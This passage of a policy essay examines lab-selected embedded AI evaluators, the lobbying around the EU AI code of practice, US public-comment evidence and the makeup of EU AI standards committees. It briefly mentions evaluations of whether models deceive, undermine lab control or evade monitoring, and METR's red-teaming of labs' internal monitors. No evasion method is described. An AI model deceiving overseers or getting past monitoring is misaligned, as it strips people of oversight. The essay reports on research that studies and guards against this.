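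In 2025 Longpre and another large group addressed how flaws should be reported once someone finds them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* borrows from software security, where researchers have long had routine ways to report bugs. Its proposals include a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing a report to every company affected. The shared system is important because a trick that defeats one chatbot often works on others. Without it, the researcher has to find the right contact at each company and hope for a reply.

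These proposals would give many people modest access on the same terms, whereas the labs' most prominent offers in 2026 give much deeper access to a few organisations the labs have chosen.

### Working inside the lab

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the access its employees have. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed the company to "employee-like access" for such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised something similar. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

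Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers would get Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

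METR had less favourable terms for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps.

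METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, and METR agreed after seeing a private version of the company's risk report and a lot of other confidential data. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody with access to only the public product could have made that judgement. Readers still can't settle the disagreement because they can't see all the evidence.

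On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with access to versions of the model saved during training.

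Transluce, a non-profit lab, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about the internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

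The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limit, because the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce will at least report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know roughly how much is missing. Apollo Research has a similar right to describe the limits on its work. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

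Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reached the same conclusion but praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to volunteer. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later phases may come closer to what Altman promised.

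These early terms may last, because officials who write guidance on embedded evaluation will probably look at what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to. The EU's AI Office is already seeking experts' views on the subject in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In September, more than 100 researchers and others tried to set stronger terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026): access equal to that of a lab's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and redactions only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons. They also wrote that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

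### The search for trusted evaluators

By September 2026 companies needed outside evaluators whom officials would trust. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios article, Curi (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. The alternatives included consultancies such as Booz Allen, a defence contractor that already evaluates AI for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in.

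METR got the most attention because it had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

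METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well placed to judge what models can do. METR's point about timing applies only to that investigation, and during the next one an investigator's spouse may be on the board of the company involved.

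In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared office that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The second objection is harder to answer because METR can keep its staff off their friends' projects but can't give itself a legal right of access to Anthropic.

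In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the network around the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. The paper traces how wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund many of the evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell had also funded the groups that inspected those companies.

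The forum wrote a standard for independence, called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce plans to report on its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, and it founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. The standard therefore can't count as an outside check on Transluce, though the arrangement isn't improper, since professions often write their own standards.

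The links are well documented, but they don't show that anyone softened a finding. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts against the idea that it simply protects the company. So does the work listed on METR's *Updates* page, in which staff spent weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI and disclosed that they had found new weaknesses. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a lab's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small consultancy. But METR can't do this work without access, and Bak-Coleman is right that no rule about money removes the fear of not being invited back.

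A shared outlook probably affects what evaluators study more than how honestly they report it. OpenAI's four pilots are mainly about whether models deceive people, escape control or get past monitoring. These are serious risks that evaluators from the effective altruist world have worried about for years. Researchers who study discrimination or the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers might have asked for different records. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. More funders and more kinds of expertise would help even if every current evaluator is honest.

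The evaluators' payment arrangements differ too. Transluce, a charity, has refused payment from OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may do excellent work, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which puts it in a different position from Transluce.

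Labs picked nearly all of these evaluators themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. This fairly describes most claims about what happens inside a lab, but "entirely" is too strong given the government testing and the academic work on released models.

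### The case for keeping access narrow

Labs have four main reasons to limit access: deep access could be dangerous, supervising visitors takes staff time, outsiders might reveal trade secrets, and waiting for them could slow down releases. It is less obvious that these are reasons to choose METR over a university group the lab has never worked with. One test is whether a reason would still exclude an unknown researcher who has the same skills as METR's staff, has passed the same background checks and has signed the same confidentiality agreement. If it would, it is a reason to prefer organisations the lab already knows.

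Some kinds of access are dangerous. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an honest evaluator might be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good example of a justified limit on access. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. If every academic had been given access, anyone who could pass as an academic could have used it too. But this risk doesn't explain every choice of who got access. Organisations that maintain widely used software had an obvious claim to it, but a vetted university team that wanted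 to check Anthropic's account of the model would have been no more dangerous than a vetted company.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. These findings called for even more secrecy because publishing a working attack before people can replace the affected systems could do great harm, even if the scientist publishing it meant well.

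The public has to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, but Britain's cybersecurity agency has been able to check it. After a briefing from the United States, the agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). An academic cryptographer with a security clearance could presumably do the same. The danger justifies keeping out everyone who hasn't been vetted, but it has nothing to do with whether the companies know the person.

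The risk of giving outside researchers access also depends heavily on what they want to study. If model weights are stolen, the lab can't undo the leak, whereas a few thousand extra queries to a model already on sale add little to what a paying customer can do. Figures on how often a lab's monitors miss bad behaviour might help an attacker slightly, but researchers could study them on the lab's premises.

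Limited capacity is a better argument for choosing familiar organisations. Charnock and colleagues accept that new safeguards take staff time and that few people at a lab may know how to run them. A new group might need weeks of help with tools that METR's team already knows. Common standards and a single contact person would reduce this work. But even if a lab can host only twenty people, it doesn't have to be the one that chooses them. An independent panel could reserve five of the twenty places for newcomers.

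Trade secrets justify confidentiality agreements and some redactions, and protecting them may also help safety if a leaked method would speed up a race between labs. They are a weaker reason to refuse inspection, because banks and drug companies have long let outsiders examine confidential records under strict rules. Concern about trade secrets may even be a reason to avoid the best-known evaluators because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, people who review several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, while a professor who studies one model at one lab has less opportunity to pass secrets between companies.

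Speed matters to a lab that is about to release a model, though some people would welcome a delay. In twenty business days, the model may change so much that the test results no longer apply. This is a problem only for testing just before release. Evaluators who follow a model through training can do much of their work earlier, and research on a model already on sale doesn't delay its release.

An evaluator that knows the lab's systems can start sooner, so speed and capacity favour organisations with a track record. But a track record comes from earlier access. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year before it gave METR's team laptops and desks. A group without that history can't easily get it, however good its people are. The advantage extends beyond the labs. After the Hugging Face incident, METR's president submitted testimony to the US Senate, and Apollo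 Research's chief executive has also spoken there. When a lab chooses its evaluators, it also helps decide which independent experts politicians will hear from.

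## Who is heard when governments consult on AI rules?

A lab can't choose who answers a public consultation the way it can choose its evaluators. A translator or a hospital should have the same chance to respond as OpenAI, but how equal their chances are depends on how officials run the consultation. The EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI through months of online meetings, some open only to the companies that make the models. American agencies accept written comments from anyone, and almost anyone can read them.

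### A voluntary code with legal effects

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but it states them broadly. Providers must document their models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. Private standards bodies will eventually fill in the technical details. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code of practice as an interim measure until they do.

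Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must prove compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. So although signing is voluntary, softer wording in the code can make the binding law easier to comply with.

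Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU law regulates how such codes are written. This left the Commission largely free to decide whom to hear and how.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included model providers, companies that build on other firms' models, civil society groups and academics. The experts published three drafts between November and March. After each one, the working groups met online and participants could send written comments. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about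 three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists that workshop and an earlier written consultation as the draft's two sources. Others had sent written answers by then, but only the providers had talked to the experts as a group.

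The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reverses this order in later rounds, putting the January and March provider workshops in the week after the working groups met. The companies could therefore respond to objections that other participants had just raised, although each round ended with a meeting for everyone.

### Claims of privileged access

On 30 April 2025 two non-profit campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting. They had interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that nearly half the companies invited to the provider workshops were American. These 15 firms included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.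 About 350 other organisations could not attend.

Those organisations could attend the working groups, but participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten at each meeting. With four or five meetings in each of three rounds, that would be 120 to 150 questions in all, fewer than one for every two of the 350 organisations. Insiders said that organisers sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.

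Smaller groups also had practical trouble. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she copied names from the screen and looked them up later to find allies. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document to be discussed. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

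Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunities is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops for providers only. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but a thousand people who could mostly only react with emojis may have had less influence than thirty who could speak.

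The campaigners work professionally against corporate lobbying, and some of their details come from unnamed sources, but the Commission's timetable confirms their central claim about access. Their least certain claim, which they attribute to their sources, is that the Commission never delivered the summaries of each provider workshop that it had promised to all participants.

### Why the providers met separately

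The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code is mainly addressed to the providers, who would have to follow it. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) refers to Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, and says the workshops let providers discuss the text directly with the chairs. The 13 experts don't seem to have published reasons of their own. They were to lead the discussions with guiding questions, some drawn from the companies' written submissions, which suggests they wanted to find out what the companies could do in practice.

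It is sensible for governments to want developers' input. Only a developer knows how long a particular test would delay a release, or whether it kept the records that a draft rule would require. An expert who gets these details wrong may write a rule that companies can meet formally but not in practice.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may have encouraged participants to speak frankly about the draft. But the workshops can't have been much use for learning about trade secrets, since a company would hardly reveal one in front of thirty competitors.

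Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. That is a fair point, and the Commission heard far more people than it had to. But it doesn't explain why writers and anti-discrimination groups had to wait until the third draft for a workshop. These groups also know things the experts needed to know, such as how an author finds out that a company has trained a model on her book.

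The drafting of the EU's AI code of practice became less open towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that a few leading American companies were getting one-to-one meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They blamed the Commission for judging the code's success by whether big companies signed it, because this let the companies use the threat of not signing as leverage. Meta had announced in February, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could instead adopt the code without any signatures and make it the official yardstick for everyone.

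Nemitz and Oueslati don't say how they knew who had seen the text. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that five members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in July, writing that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while nobody had consulted Parliament on important late changes. Neither account is first-hand. If they are right, this inequality was more serious than the one in the workshops, because a company could threaten not to sign the code because of a sentence its critics had never read.

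### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies the code would cover. Wavestone helped French firms adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on several providers' technology. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

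On 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. They argued that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. By then the Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint, but earlier cases suggest the complaint was plausible. In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about conflicts of interest before giving the asset manager BlackRock a contract for a study on banking supervision (Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). In 2023 the Commission cancelled a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might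 think the result biased, according to a European Ombudsman case summary (2023).

Insiders said that the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised the written comments for the people drafting the code. Whoever condenses hundreds of submissions influences which objections the drafters notice. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that the ties were not illegal or automatically a conflict of interest, but could still compromise the consultants' advice.

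### Did the text move towards the companies?

The changes to the rules on discrimination are the best evidence that companies influenced the drafts. The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk. The second separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess, from "additional risks for consideration", which they could ignore. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the optional group, and the experts put it there in the third draft.

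Torchio and Goodger date this change to the second draft, which would mean the companies were asking for something they already had. The campaigners' order of events is more plausible. The order matters because the companies' request could only have influenced a text written after it.

A specific request followed by the same specific change is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance between a law and an industry's wishes. The evidence here is still incomplete, because the lobbying papers went to national governments and the campaigners don't show that the experts saw them. National officials had workshops with the experts and may have passed the argument on. The companies could also have made it in the provider workshops, but missing minutes again make this hard to check.

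The experts drafting the code also faced political pressure. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could kill the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the code would not create any extra burden. Experts who wanted the Commission to approve their work might have softened it even if they had never heard from Google.

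The final version partly reversed the earlier changes. According to Torchio and Goodger, it dropped the disputed two-tier list and requires companies to analyse whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. They still want a later revision to add discrimination. Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians who led work on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that the providers had also won important concessions.

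The final code kept the requirement for external evaluation. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the campaigners that companies had resisted it, though much less than they resisted the copyright rules. A new model with systemic risk needs outside evaluators, who get free access to its most capable versions. A company can skip this if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The exemption could become a large loophole, but Torchio and Goodger think companies may rarely want to use it, since they like to advertise each new model as a big advance.

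On copyright, the second draft would have required companies to do "due diligence" on datasets bought or borrowed from others, but the third required only reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them. Whistleblower protection disappeared from the final text, and the parliamentarians complained of late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, also objected, calling the final code too prescriptive and saying that its provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

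If the companies did cause these losses, the result would be weak capture at most, because the public is probably still better off with this code than with no code. The alternative in August 2025 was broad duties with no agreed way to meet them. The second draft is a fairer comparison. Relative to that draft, the companies gained ground on discrimination for a few months and on copyright for longer, but they never got rid of the external evaluators.

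### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction.

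Signing the code also gives companies continued access. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce could settle much of what a phrase like "similarly safe" means in practice. Companies will need somewhere to ask about such phrases, but a group that lost the argument about a clause in 2025 would have good reason to want to know how the taskforce interprets it.

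Anyone who wasn't heard while the code was being drafted has few ways to change it before it is reviewed, which Torchio and Goodger expect to happen by 2027. A member of the European Parliament, for example, complained that the code seemed to excuse providers in some circumstances from recording how much energy their models use, although the AI Act requires this. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. When the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

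### What Americans put in writing

American agencies invite comments on draft rules and publish requests for information when they have no rule in mind yet. They post most comments on a public website, so researchers can see what each company or campaign group told the government.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to examine who supplies evidence about AI. The researchers searched for official notices that mentioned AI and kept 40, from 10 agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These notices drew 13,698 comments, of which the researchers analysed 2,664 after exclusions.

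The researchers first marked up 101 comments by hand, noting each sentence that cited a source. Then they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the whole collection, and compared its results with their own. The model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 82 percent of those it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using simple rules where they could and a second AI model or their own judgement for the rest.

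Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length. They also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for notices that attract more citations than others. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate.

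| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not a statistically reliable difference from business.

Universities and government bodies stand out for their use of research. Only civil society groups and trade associations reliably made more use of legal sources than businesses did, and many trade associations speak for businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company may send an informal letter while its association makes the legal argument. Counting companies and their associations separately makes industry look less well prepared than it is.

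The researchers conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. That conclusion is too strong for the flooding tactic that Wagner described, because flooding relies on length and the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also left out attachments, where a company might put a 300-page technical report. Their result does count against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with dense, heavily sourced argument on each page.

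Some of the labels are also generous. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who give officials a wider range of options, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a campaigner can cite twenty sources that all support the same demand, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations. And a company that reports its own test results may tell an agency something new without citing anything.

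### Eight thousand short letters

The largest group the researchers excluded was comments shorter than two pages. There were 10,452 of these, about three-quarters of the total, and individuals had sent 8,327 of them. Most of the others were form letters about a paragraph long. The researchers also removed near-identical copies from organised campaigns. In one pair they reproduce, an artist and the owner of a small animation business used almost the same words to say that AI companies had taken their work without consent and were now competing with them for clients.

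Tran and colleagues set aside short letters, which is reasonable in a study of citations because such letters rarely have any. The results therefore describe organisations and a minority of unusually thorough individuals. Finding out whether agencies listen to the general public would require studying the excluded letters. Letters without citations can still inform the government, for example when a few thousand artists say that they are losing work.

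Tran and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Balla and others that found mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

### Supplying evidence and being heeded

The study counts the comments people sent and does not examine how officials used them. Many of the 40 notices have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments.

Tran and colleagues summarise mixed results from research on other subjects. Studies from 1998 and 2002 found little evidence that businesses' comments had disproportionate influence. In 2006, however, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found a bias towards business, and later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had an outsized effect on final rules. If that holds for AI, companies may gain more influence from four citations than a university gains from nine.

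Such a bias can have innocent explanations. In a 2024 survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company that has to carry out a rule may be the only one able to tell officials that a required step is impossible, and they would be right to change that step.

An agency's official reply to comments can mislead readers about who had influence, because the agency may cite a company many times and still reject all its points. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court.

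### Open letters and closed meetings

The European and American cases are hard to compare directly, because participants in the EU code could also send written comments and American officials also meet companies in private. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. This advantage may help explain why business comments cite so few sources, since a company that expects to meet officials soon has less need to put its best evidence in a letter. The study can't test this, and companies may simply think their experience is evidence enough.

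Outsiders can more easily rebut a bad argument made in a public comment than one made in a closed workshop. Suppose a lab writes in a public comment that outside evaluation would delay every release by six months. An evaluator who has done the work in four weeks can reply, and officials will have both figures. If the lab says the same thing in a closed workshop, the evaluator won't know about the claim. The experts may be sceptical, but they would have to find the counter-evidence themselves.

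Meetings are better than written comments for working out details. In a workshop, an expert can ask why a clause allows a six-month delay, learn that most of it comes from security checks, and rewrite the clause so that the checks start earlier. A written exchange might take two more drafts to get that far. Civil society groups evidently agreed, since they kept asking for a workshop instead of settling for the comment form.

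Outsiders also need a record of the consultation to find out who prevailed. Love could study 854 American rules because the comments and the agencies' replies are public. For the EU code, anyone can compare the published drafts, but without minutes of the provider workshops, they can't tell which changes came from the workshops.

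## Who writes the technical standards?

The AI Act leaves many of its details to technical standards, which describe an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Private organisations write these standards, and the public can't read the minutes of their meetings, as with the provider workshops. The first standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They matter less than the code of practice for a frontier lab's newest model, but they matter a lot to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that sell AI tools to other businesses.

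### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

European standards are voluntary. But some are "harmonised", meaning that the European Commission requested them to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a legal "presumption of conformity", according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

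Suppose two companies sell hiring software, and the Act requires both to have a quality management system. One follows the harmonised standard, so regulators presume that it complies. The other designs its own system, perhaps a better one, and has to show that this system meets the Act's requirements. Most companies will follow the standard if they can.

In February 2026 the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman. It has five main steps.

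1. The Commission requests a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for AI. It amended the request in 2025, after the Act had passed.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
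5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

The European Parliament and member states can object even after that, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

AI standards can now skip the formal vote when the result of the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents this as a temporary way to save time. When the vote is skipped, comments made during the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out a serious flaw and the Commission didn't catch it too, companies could rely on the flawed version for years.

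The first AI Act standard to be finished was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Others are well behind. A draft on how AI systems should keep logs reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as its publication date.

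### Counting the members of JTC 21

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts these standards. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in 2021 and don't publish a list of its members. It has five working groups.

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that also investigated the code of practice, tried to list the people who work on JTC 21. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on it or whom others described as doing so, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. The resulting January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, identifies 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society, and the remaining 29 were in none of these groups.

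More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the list, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The researchers could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was 200, their count missed 57 people, and the share from companies and consultancies was between 39 percent (if none of the 57 came from industry) and about 68 percent (if all of them did). The researchers saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants find clients on LinkedIn, so they may have been easier to find there than civil servants.

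A March 2025 survey of JTC 21 members by the committee's inclusiveness group seems to contradict the count. According to the European Commission, the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission doesn't say how many people replied or whether consultants counted as independents. If they did, both results could be right, because 62 percent of the people on the campaigners' list were not company employees. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check.

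### Votes, travel and drafting

National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR vote on JTC 21's standards after their own AI committees have agreed on a position. JTC 21's members don't vote as individuals, so counting the experts may understate or overstate industry's power.

Corporate Europe Observatory found industry majorities in the three national committees it examined. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standards work, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In France, civil society made up 4 percent of the members.

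A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making similar points and then turning out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. This gives the company a say in how those countries' positions are presented, but it doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because the rules require a delegation's leader to present the position its national committee has agreed on.

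Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have a right to take part in European standards work but can't vote. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

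The few people who write the text probably have much of the influence. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept up with the work and at most five did the writing. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that companies send in their internal policies, and that whoever already has a policy can frame the draft. A small firm without a policy has to argue over wording that others proposed.

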